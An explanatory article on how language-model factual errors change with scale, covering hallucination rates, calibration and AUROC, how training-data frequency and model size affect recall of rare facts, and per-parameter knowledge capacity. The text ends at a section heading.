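# Which factual errors of language models shrink with scale and which persist

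## Not knowing a fact and not knowing that one does not know it

A language model can answer a factual question with a falsehood in the same fluent tone it uses for the truth. Researchers call such a falsehood a hallucination. Models have become much better at answering factual questions, but without a search tool even leading ones still hallucinate on short questions with one clear answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that most of the improvement came from models storing more facts, and little of it from models getting better at distinguishing the facts they have stored from those they haven't.

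Recalling a fact and recognizing that one cannot recall it are separate abilities, and most wrong answers involve a failure of both. The model lacks the fact or cannot produce it, and then answers anyway. Greater size may fix the first failure but leave the second unchanged or even make it worse.

### How a model comes to hold facts

A model's abilities depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn incoming text into a prediction. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

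Training sets the values of a model's parameters. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, an algorithm feeds the model text from a very large corpus. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns facts through this process, without anyone entering them one by one. For example, when a sentence about where a television series first aired ends in the name of a station, the model can predict that name well only if its parameters link the series to the station.

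In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained models from the open OLMo series and continued pretraining them with added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. They tracked the probability the models gave to key words from those passages. It jumped after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text, but the gains accumulated over ten exposures spaced a hundred training steps apart. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion, but a model further along in pretraining gained no more per exposure than the same model at an earlier stage. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that a larger corpus helps mainly because it presents more facts, more often. In *LMEnt* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model kept both learning and forgetting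 real facts as training continued.

Most facts appear rarely in web text, while a small fraction appear constantly, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. A long-tail fact is one that appears in few documents of the corpus.

A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a model with 32 billion parameters. Pretraining took about 47 days. It began with about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, followed by 100 billion aimed at mathematics, code and question answering, and 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle. Post-training took about nine days. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and then went through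 reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

Pretraining supplies most of the text from which a model could learn facts. Post-training strongly influences what the model does when it doesn't know a fact. Google's Gemma team reports in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) that post-training examples of hedging, refusal and attribution to a given text improved factual accuracy scores.

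"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or the training compute, which grows roughly with the product of the other two.

### Closed-book questions

Researchers test what a model can produce from its parameters with closed-book questions, which it must answer without documents or search. The term comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), who trained Google's T5 models on this task in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. On the quiz collection TriviaQA, the score rose from 29.1% at 220 million parameters to 50.1% at 11 billion. Grading was a weak point, because an answer counted only if it matched the reference text. They reread 150 answers that the automatic grading had marked wrong on another question set, and only 62% were plain errors.

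Later tests use a language model as the grader. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have a single undisputed answer, such as the US station on which the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* debuted (KVOS-TV). The grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "not attempted" mark helps separate not knowing a fact from not knowing that one does not know it, because a test that counts only right answers gives zero to both a false station name and an "I don't know". Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of their questions were faulty, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned selection of 1,000.

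A model may hold a fact in its parameters and still answer a plain question about it incorrectly, so a wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing. *HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations by whether the model holds the fact. Below, saying that a model "knows" a fact means only that it answers the question about it correctly.

### The share of wrong answers

Suppose each reply to a set of questions is correct, partly correct, incorrect, or an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define two ratios:

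accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + abstentions)

The denominator of the hallucination rate covers everything the model failed to get right. As a share of all questions, that is 1 − accuracy. It follows that

share of wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

The first factor shrinks as a model learns more facts. The second describes its behaviour on the questions it cannot answer correctly. Take two invented models, and leave partly correct answers aside:

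| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | 30% | 90% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% |
| Abstentions | 56% | 4% |
| Net score | −4 | +24 |

The large model answers three times as many questions correctly as the small one, but it also gives more wrong answers, 36 per hundred questions compared with 24. Its hallucination rate would have to be below 60% for it to give fewer wrong answers than the small model.

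The large model is not necessarily worse for making more errors. Its net score in the last row, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is clearly higher. It is also more accurate on the questions it attempts, getting 60 of 96 right, while the small model gets 20 of 44. But the net score gives an error the same weight as a correct answer. If an error does more than three and a third times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the small model ranks higher, because 60 − 36k is less than 20 − 24k when k, the ratio of harm to good, exceeds 40/12. Oddly, a model that declined every question would get a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

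Some real models show the same pattern. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% of the questions right and 19.6% wrong, while Claude 3 Opus, the larger model of the same series, got 23.5% right and 36.9% wrong. By the formula above, the hallucination rate was 21% for Haiku and 48% for Opus. By contrast, the share of wrong answers fell from 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 60.8% for GPT-4o, because the larger model knew more. These two models almost never declined to answer, so the hallucination rate was 98 or 99% for both. Neither company has published the parameter counts or training data of its models, so the two pairs illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence about the effect of size.

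### Why a hallucination rate is not a user's risk

The hallucination rate excludes questions the model answers correctly, so a rate of 90% does not mean that nine in ten answers are false. If a model answers 98% of its users' questions correctly and gives false answers to 90% of the rest, it answers 1.8% of all questions falsely.

Benchmark accuracy is no guide to that 98% either, because benchmark builders look for hard questions. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts from questions that reflect many users' interests but keeps only those that remain difficult for models. This selection lowers accuracy and may also change the hallucination rate, since a model may decline obscure questions more often than ones that only look easy. Instructions matter too, and few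 ordinary users tell a model to answer only if it is confident, as Jackson and colleagues do. Closed-book benchmarks also don't measure how an assistant answers when it can search the web.

### Confidence: calibration and discrimination

To decline at the right moments, a model needs some signal of how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers can use the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, how often it gives the same answer when the question is repeated, or the percentage it gives when asked how confident it is (its verbalised confidence). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, caution that these signals are not interchangeable, because one can track accuracy well in a model where another does not.

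Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Under the definition of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a perfectly calibrated model is right with probability p whenever its confidence is p. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. To measure how far a model departs from this, one sorts its answers into bins by confidence and computes

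expected calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right. It gives another 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Grouping the same answers into different confidence bins can give a somewhat different figure.

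Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the average level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. That curve plots, for every possible confidence threshold, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area has a simpler meaning:

AUROC = probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one

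*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the AUROC as the fraction of bets one would win by betting on the more confident answer in each pair of one right and one wrong answer. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

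Calibration and the ability to discriminate right answers from wrong ones can occur separately. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out errors (AUROC 0.5, with ties counted as half a win). A model that gave 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones would discriminate perfectly but would be very poorly calibrated if it erred often.

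For abstention, discrimination matters more than calibration. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71, which they consider typical of published results. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer when its confidence is low, the model must also withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it must still withhold about 28%. Rescaling the confidence values to improve calibration would not help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

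Researchers use "calibration" in different senses. Jackson and colleagues use it to mean that a model declines the questions it cannot answer, which is closer to what discrimination makes possible.

### Larger models and newer models

A comparison between a weak model and a strong one is usually poor evidence about the effect of size, because several things differ at once. A new generation tends to come with a different corpus, post-training and architecture. The models in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also have a thinking mode, in which they generate intermediate text before the final answer. The smallest, with an effective 2.3 billion parameters, roughly matches the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model on general benchmarks. Another has 26 billion parameters but activates only 3.8 billion for each token, so even its size is ambiguous. For factual knowledge, the total seems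 the better guide, since in Li's data it predicts scores on factual questions better than the active count does.

Factual recall has not followed the same trend. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 a score of 75.6% on the mathematics test MATH, compared with 55.6% for the older 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. On SimpleQA, the newer model scores 4.0% and the older one 9.2%. Ettinger and colleagues compare an older and a newer Olmo model, both with 32 billion parameters. Scores rose from 0.9 to 78.1 on the 2025 questions of AIME, a mathematics competition, but fell from 37.2 to 30.9 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. This comparison does not isolate the effect of model age, since only the newer model generates thinking text. But Li similarly found, across 100 open models with known release dates, that later models showed no detectable gain on rare facts at equal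 size.

Comparisons within one family, where a developer trains several sizes in much the same way, come closer to isolating size, but they can still mislead. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was trained on 14 trillion tokens and the 1-billion version on 2 trillion, so the larger model had seven times the data and used roughly 190 times the computation. The cleanest case is *Pythia* (2023), a suite of models whose sizes span several orders of magnitude but which share one architecture and the same training data in the same order. A fact that appears five times in the training of one Pythia model therefore appears five times, at the same points, in the training of the others. Computation still rises with size, because each token passes through more parameters.

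## How often a fact appears in the training data, and how large the model is

A model is more likely to answer a factual question correctly when many documents in its training corpus mention the fact, and a larger model needs fewer such documents. It is less clear how far size can make up for rarity. By one early estimate, a model would need a quadrillion parameters or more to answer questions about rare facts well, but models hundreds of times smaller now answer many such questions.

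### Counting the documents that mention a fact

The estimate comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They compared the answers of language models with the text on which the models had trained. It is hard to count how often a corpus states a fact, because the same fact can appear in countless wordings. So they counted the documents that mention both of the things the fact connects. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are Dante and Florence. The procedure had four steps:

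1. They ran an entity linker over five corpora. This is a program that finds names in a text and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. The 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.
2. They ran the same program on the questions and answers of TriviaQA and of Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google.
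3. For each question they chose one answer entity, the most common one among the accepted answers, and one question entity, the one that shares the most documents with the answer entity.
4. They counted the documents that contain both entities and called these the relevant documents.

Kandpal and colleagues' document counts only roughly measure how often a fact appears in the training data. To check the counts, they read one document labeled relevant for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful but not enough. For instance, a document might name the Chrysler Building and its architect without mentioning that it was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. The method's precision is therefore about 60% if partly useful documents count as relevant, but only 33% if a document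 must state the fact. Kandpal and colleagues also dropped every question with a count of zero as a probable linking error, so their results don't cover facts that are missing from the corpus.

Even so, the number of relevant documents predicted accuracy well. In BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, the largest model correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. The GPT-Neo models, which were trained on a different corpus, showed the same pattern.

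It matters that both entities appear in the same document. The number of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, also correlates with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose two entities share fewer than five documents.

### Evidence that frequency is the cause

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They used questions from Natural Questions that five people had answered with the relevant text in front of them, and graded one person's answer against those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This does not measure what people remember, but it suggests that questions about rare facts are no more confusing than the rest. The GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern when given the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. From memory, they did worst on the questions about rare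 facts, so they have trouble recalling the facts, not understanding the questions.

To test the causal link, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of English web text. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, and the difference between them was small.

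The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. That made it slightly worse overall, but it was much worse on the affected questions. The experiment shows that a model needs the documents to answer the questions. It does not confirm the exact shape of the curve, because Kandpal and colleagues removed all the relevant documents for each question rather than a portion of them.

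### Popularity as a substitute for counting

Most companies do not publish their training corpora, so other researchers have used a subject's popularity as a stand-in for the number of training documents that mention it. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects ranging from famous to obscure, and measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. Accuracy rose with popularity for nearly all of the 16 kinds of fact they tested. The correlation was stronger in larger models, at roughly 0.4 for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

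In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted films, books, scholars and other subjects by popularity and divided each list into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. More than 99.9% of film titles fell into the least popular group. GPT-4 answered 40.3% of questions correctly in the most popular group, 33.4% in the middle one and 19.0% in the least popular one. Sun and colleagues told the models to reply "unsure" when not confident, so these figures depend on the model's caution as well as its knowledge.

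The early studies disagree about how much model size helps with rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found that it hardly helps. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Kandpal and colleagues found that size helps a lot with rare facts, although progress was slower than they thought necessary. Guessing may explain part of the disagreement. A model can often guess a person's country from their name, so some of the smaller model's 15% probably came from guesses, which would hide differences in recall between models.

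Whether popular or rare subjects gain more from scale also depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or in proportion to the starting accuracy. In the data of Sun and colleagues, accuracy on the most popular group of subjects rose from 19.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA to 25.9% for the 65-billion version, a gain of 6.9 percentage points, or 36%. Accuracy on the least popular group rose from 5.4% to 8.7%, a gain of 3.3 points, or 61%.

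Sun and colleagues also found that the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA did no better overall than the 33-billion-parameter one (17.8% against 18.2%), although both had trained on the same data. They suggested that beyond a certain size, the amount of training data matters more. But this comparison covers only one doubling of size in one model family, and later results from much larger models suggest that increasing size further does help.

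### One formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured both effects together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly literature, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32 works. Their main analysis covers 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. All 16 are dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token.

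An automated service called SourceVerify looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the catalogues. Matching details raised the reference's score and contradicted ones lowered it. A language model then gave a second score for whether the reference fitted the topic. The reference's quality is the product of the two scores and runs from 0 to 1, so a real paper cited with the wrong year gets partial credit. Because Smith co-founded SourceVerify, a conflict of interest, the other four authors checked a sample of 288 references. They agreed with the service in 94% of their ratings and found no fabricated reference that it had accepted as real.

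The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted is

quality = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The fitted values are a = 1.48, b = 0.46 and c = −5.19. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the sum in the brackets is 2.73 + 1.84 − 5.19 = −0.62, which gives a quality of 0.35. With a million works, the quality would be 0.57.

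The formula explains 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42%, and the topic count adds 18 percentage points. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size. For example, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 had average qualities of 0.32 and 0.05.

Within single families, the share of variance explained rises to between 74% and 94%, but each family has only three to six models, and a line through three rising points usually fits well. Averaging also raises the share. When Smith and colleagues averaged each model's quality over all topics, size alone explained 79% of the variance among the 16 models.

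### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the formula by comparing a fact to a signal that has to stand out from noise. A network represents facts as directions in a space with N dimensions. If it stores more than N facts, which is called superposition, some directions must overlap, so reading out one fact also picks up traces of others. This overlap is the noise. For random directions it is typically about 1/√N, so it shrinks as models grow.

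The signal, on this account, gets stronger each time the fact appears in training. If f is the frequency of the fact and the signal grows as some power s of it, the model recalls the fact when

f^s > 1/√N, which is the same as s log f + ½ log N > 0

The logarithms add up, so a high frequency can make up for a small model, and vice versa. To get from single facts to whole topics, Smith and colleagues assume that a few facts in each topic are common and most are rare. As a model grows, the noise falls and the model recalls rarer and rarer facts. Their fit does not measure how many facts a parameter can hold, but other experiments do.

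This account motivates the formula but doesn't prove it. Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it is a convenient curve that stays between 0 and 1. They also assume that signal strength, usable dimensions and fact frequency follow power laws, and they can't test these assumptions separately with their data.

If larger models reach further down the list, the works they recall correctly should be less famous, and this prediction did hold up. The median work that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recalled had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The trend was similar across ten models from the four families.

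### Floor, ramp and ceiling

Models on the flat bottom part of the S-shaped curve fill in a template more than they recall works. The smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters gave "Smith" as the first author of at least one reference in each of the 24 topics.

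Where accuracy is still rising, models often recall a real work but get some of its details wrong. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and could not verify 42%. The figures were 63% and 18% for the 70-billion version, and 72% and 13% for the 405-billion version.

Once quality is near its ceiling, making a model larger improves it little. The largest closed models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had an average quality of 0.76 to 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 0.85, so the closed models' scores were not a firm limit.

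How much a larger model or a larger literature helps therefore depends on the starting point. The fitted formula gives these values:

| Quality before | With ten times the parameters | With ten times the works on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Ten times as many works on a topic help about as much as doubling the size of the model, and matching the effect of a tenfold larger model would take about 1,600 times as many works. But the broadest topic in the study has about 270,000 times as many works as the narrowest, while the largest of the 16 models is only 405 times the size of the smallest. Over these full ranges, the number of works has about two thirds as much effect as model size.

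### What a count of publications cannot separate

The number of works on a topic is a much cruder measure than Kandpal and colleagues' count of documents for each question, because it mixes how often the corpus repeats a given fact with how many different facts there are to know. A new paper on climate change may cite a classic study again, which gives a model another mention of that study to learn from, but the paper is also one more work that the model could name. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not separate these two effects.

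The models could choose which references to give, which made narrow topics harder. To list ten real works on climate change, a model needs to have learned only ten of more than a million. For school dropout prevention in rural areas, it needs nearly a third of the works OpenAlex lists on the topic. A real paper on school dropout in general might also get only half marks for relevance to that narrow topic, while almost any real paper in the field would fit a broad one. Lower quality on narrow topics therefore need not mean that the model recalls each work less well. The value b = 0.46 is best read as the effect of a larger literature, not of repeating one fact more often. The citation counts are better evidence about the effect of repetition, since they compare works within the same topics.

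The relation between topic count and quality was positive in 37 of the 38 models, but its strength varied, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro the rank correlation was only 0.02. Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, where nearly all references are correct. Yet they also report that this model scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout (the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion). The 0.43 comes from a single list of up to ten references, so it is weak evidence for a general claim about rare topics.

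### The quadrillion-parameter estimate

Kandpal and colleagues had made a much more pessimistic extrapolation. They plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and the points fell almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.98). They then extended the line to the accuracy of people, or of a strong system trained for the task. In their introduction they give one quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵) as an example of the size needed, but in the analysis they estimate more than a quintillion (10¹⁸).

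No one appears to have published results for current models on exactly those questions, but *SimpleQA Verified* offers an indirect test. It describes its questions as mostly about niche knowledge, some of which may appear on very few websites. One is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season. But the questions were chosen based on earlier models' errors rather than a count of documents, so some of the facts may be less rare than they seem.

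The cleanest recent comparison of sizes comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives scores for two base models that trained on nearly the same amount of text with largely the same settings:

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion | |
| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion | |
| TriviaQA | 82.8% | 85.6% | 2.8 points |
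| SimpleQA Verified | 30.1% | 55.2% | 25.1 points |
| FACTS Parametric | 33.9% | 62.6% | 28.7 points |

FACTS Parametric is the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*. The model with 5.6 times the parameters scored at least 25 points higher on both hard tests, but barely higher on TriviaQA, which mostly asks about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents.

This reverses the pattern that Mallen and colleagues found in 2022, when size helped mainly with popular facts. The S-shaped curve explains both results. In 2022, popular facts were on the steep part of the curve and rare ones were on the flat part at the bottom. Now popular facts are near the top, and many rarer ones have reached the steep part. Applying the size coefficient of Smith and colleagues to V4-Flash's scores predicts that V4-Pro will reach 57% on SimpleQA Verified and 61% on FACTS Parametric, close to its actual scores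 of 55.2% and 62.6%. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the coefficient comes from dense models and a different task. For TriviaQA, the same calculation gives 94%, which is too high, perhaps because exact matching rejects some correct answers.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model in the series, which has 552 billion parameters in its main network. The model scored 42.3% on SimpleQA Verified, between the other two, but it trained on 45 trillion tokens, so its position between them does not isolate the effect of size. Factors other than size also matter, since DeepSeek's older V3.2 has 671 billion parameters but scored 28.3%, slightly below the much smaller V4-Flash. Li found that later models know no more rare facts on average than earlier models of equal size, but this pair is an exception.

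Closed models have scored higher. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The company has not published their sizes, so it is unclear whether size explains the increase.

A low score on this test can reflect declined questions rather than missing knowledge. When the research group Epoch AI independently ran *SimpleQA Verified* without giving models further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that a wrong guess carries no penalty. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. A high score can overstate a model's knowledge if the questions leaked into its training data, which Epoch AI suspects happened with one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

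Scores on PopQA have improved less. GPT-3 scored 35% in 2022. Ettinger and colleagues compared two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models, and the older one scored slightly above 35% and the newer one slightly below. Such small gaps mean little because the prompts may have differed. The Olmo models are much smaller than GPT-3, but these scores give no sign that better training has made size unimportant for facts of this kind.

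### Why a line fitted to BLOOM may mislead

V4-Pro has about 1/600 of a quadrillion parameters and answers more than half of the questions on SimpleQA Verified. This suggests that the extrapolation is a poor guide to what larger models can achieve, but does not strictly refute it, because the questions and the target are different.

Accuracy probably follows a curve rather than a straight line as models grow. Suppose a model gets 5% of rare questions right and improves along a sigmoid with the size coefficient of Smith and colleagues. Three successive tenfold increases in size then raise its accuracy to 19%, 50% and 82%. A straight line through the first two values, 5% and 19%, would reach 82% only after about five and a half tenfold increases, which overestimates the necessary size by a factor of several hundred. A straight line fits the BLOOM models closely, but a short stretch of a curve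 can look straight. Those models span about two and a half powers of ten in size, and the line to a quintillion parameters extends almost seven powers of ten beyond the largest.

The line also holds the training data fixed. Kandpal and colleagues considered larger corpora but thought that moderate increases, such as fivefold, would help little. By their curve, five times as many relevant documents would add about seven points. But the largest models of that time were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and DeepSeek's on more than 32 trillion, roughly a hundred times as many. If the number of documents about a given fact grew in proportion, the same curve would add about 20 points without any extra parameters. Whether it did is uncertain, because developers filter out duplicates and low-quality pages, and new text may mostly repeat what is already common. Kandpal and colleagues found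 that largely the same facts were common or rare in each corpus they compared, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, but rank correlations don't measure how many documents each fact has.

BLOOM is an unusual basis for a forecast because it was trained on many languages, while the test used only English. When Kandpal and colleagues repeated the forecast with GPT-Neo models and with TriviaQA, the required model size was again enormous, but it varied from case to case.

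Finally, the target accuracy was very high. The people whose accuracy the model had to match could see the text containing the answer, and the trained system also looked up passages. The extrapolation therefore gives the size at which a model without documents would match readers who have them. A much smaller model could still be very useful when answering from memory.

Rare facts are still difficult. Gemini 3 Pro failed on more than a quarter of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, and the best accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of professional knowledge, is 68%. Some of these failures involve facts that the model has stored but fails to recall, which often happens with rare facts in large models. No one can yet draw a curve like Kandpal and colleagues' for the leading models on the very rarest facts, because that would require counting documents in training data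 that the companies keep private.

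## How many facts a model of a given size can hold

A model can store only a limited number of unrelated facts, however it is trained, because each parameter can hold only so much information. In controlled experiments the limit is about two bits of factual information per parameter, enough for about 42 million short biographies in a model with a billion parameters. Models that learn from web text probably hold far fewer facts, because the rest of the text also takes up capacity.

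### The counting argument

Suppose a model has W parameters of b bits each. The parameters then have at most 2^(bW) different settings. Each setting produces one fixed set of answers, if the model always outputs its most probable answer. Now take N questions with V possible answers each, where no answer gives a clue to any other. There are V^N possible answer keys. A model that can learn any of these keys needs at least one setting for each:

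2^(bW) ≥ V^N, which is the same as W ≥ N log₂ V / b

An answer key for a million questions, each with 1,024 possible answers, contains ten million bits, because each answer takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A model with 16-bit parameters therefore needs at least 625,000 parameters to store the key. Doubling the number of questions doubles this minimum.

The number of bits needed to store a fact depends on how many alternatives there are, not on the length of the answer. In Li's example, a founding year that must lie between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits. A fact that follows from other facts takes no extra bits in principle, and one that a good guess would often get right takes few. The bound is therefore strictest for arbitrary facts, which nobody could guess or derive.

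Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove a formal version of this bound. They also construct feed-forward layers, one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model, that store as many facts as the bound allows, to within a constant factor. Researchers have to measure how many bits a parameter holds after ordinary training, because the proof does not give that number.

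### Two bits per parameter

Measuring how many facts a model can hold requires a training set whose information content is known exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built one from biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun at random, then wrote them into a short biography. There are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so each biography contains log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴) = 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

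They then measured how much uncertainty remained after training. If the model gives a person's correct attributes a combined probability of p, then

bits learned about the person = 47.6 + log₂ p

A model that guesses at random has learned 0 bits about each person, and one that is always certain and right has learned 47.6. A model that knows everything except which of two equally probable employers is correct has learned 46.6. The model's capacity is the sum of these bits over all the people, plus a similar term for their names, divided by the number of parameters.

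Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, mostly of the GPT-2 design, on 10,000 to 10 million biographies. Each fact appeared 1,000 times, in varied wording. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When the biographies contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of them. Changing the number of attributes, the length of the values or the architecture left the capacity near 2 bits per parameter. Even models without feed-forward layers came close to that capacity, so the attention layers, which carry information between words, must store facts too. After some training on question answering, the models could also answer questions about most of the people.

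At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters holds

1,000,000,000 × 2 / 47.6 ≈ 42 million biographies

Other training conditions gave lower capacities:

| Condition | Bits per parameter | Biographies per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 | 42 million |
| The same, with parameters rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 15 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 21 million |
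| 100 exposures, with seven eighths junk text | 0.05 | 1 million |
| 1,000 exposures, with seven eighths junk text | 0.77 | 16 million |

The last column is an extrapolation, since the models had at most half a billion parameters. Reaching the top row would also take about 4 trillion tokens of text, if each of the 42 million biographies is about 100 tokens long and is shown 1,000 times.

Rounding the parameters from 16 bits to 8 bits after training barely reduced the models' capacity for facts, so each 8-bit parameter could store 2 bits of facts, a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity by more than half.

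The junk text described 100 million other invented people, each so rarely that the models could learn almost nothing about them. It still slowed the learning of the useful biographies, by a factor of up to 20 at 100 exposures. Junk that kept repeating facts about the same 1,000 people did no harm. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of every useful biography, the factor at 100 exposures fell from 20 to 2. They suggest that developers could get a similar effect by starting each training document with the name of its website, such as wikipedia.org.

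### Why another experiment found 3.6 bits

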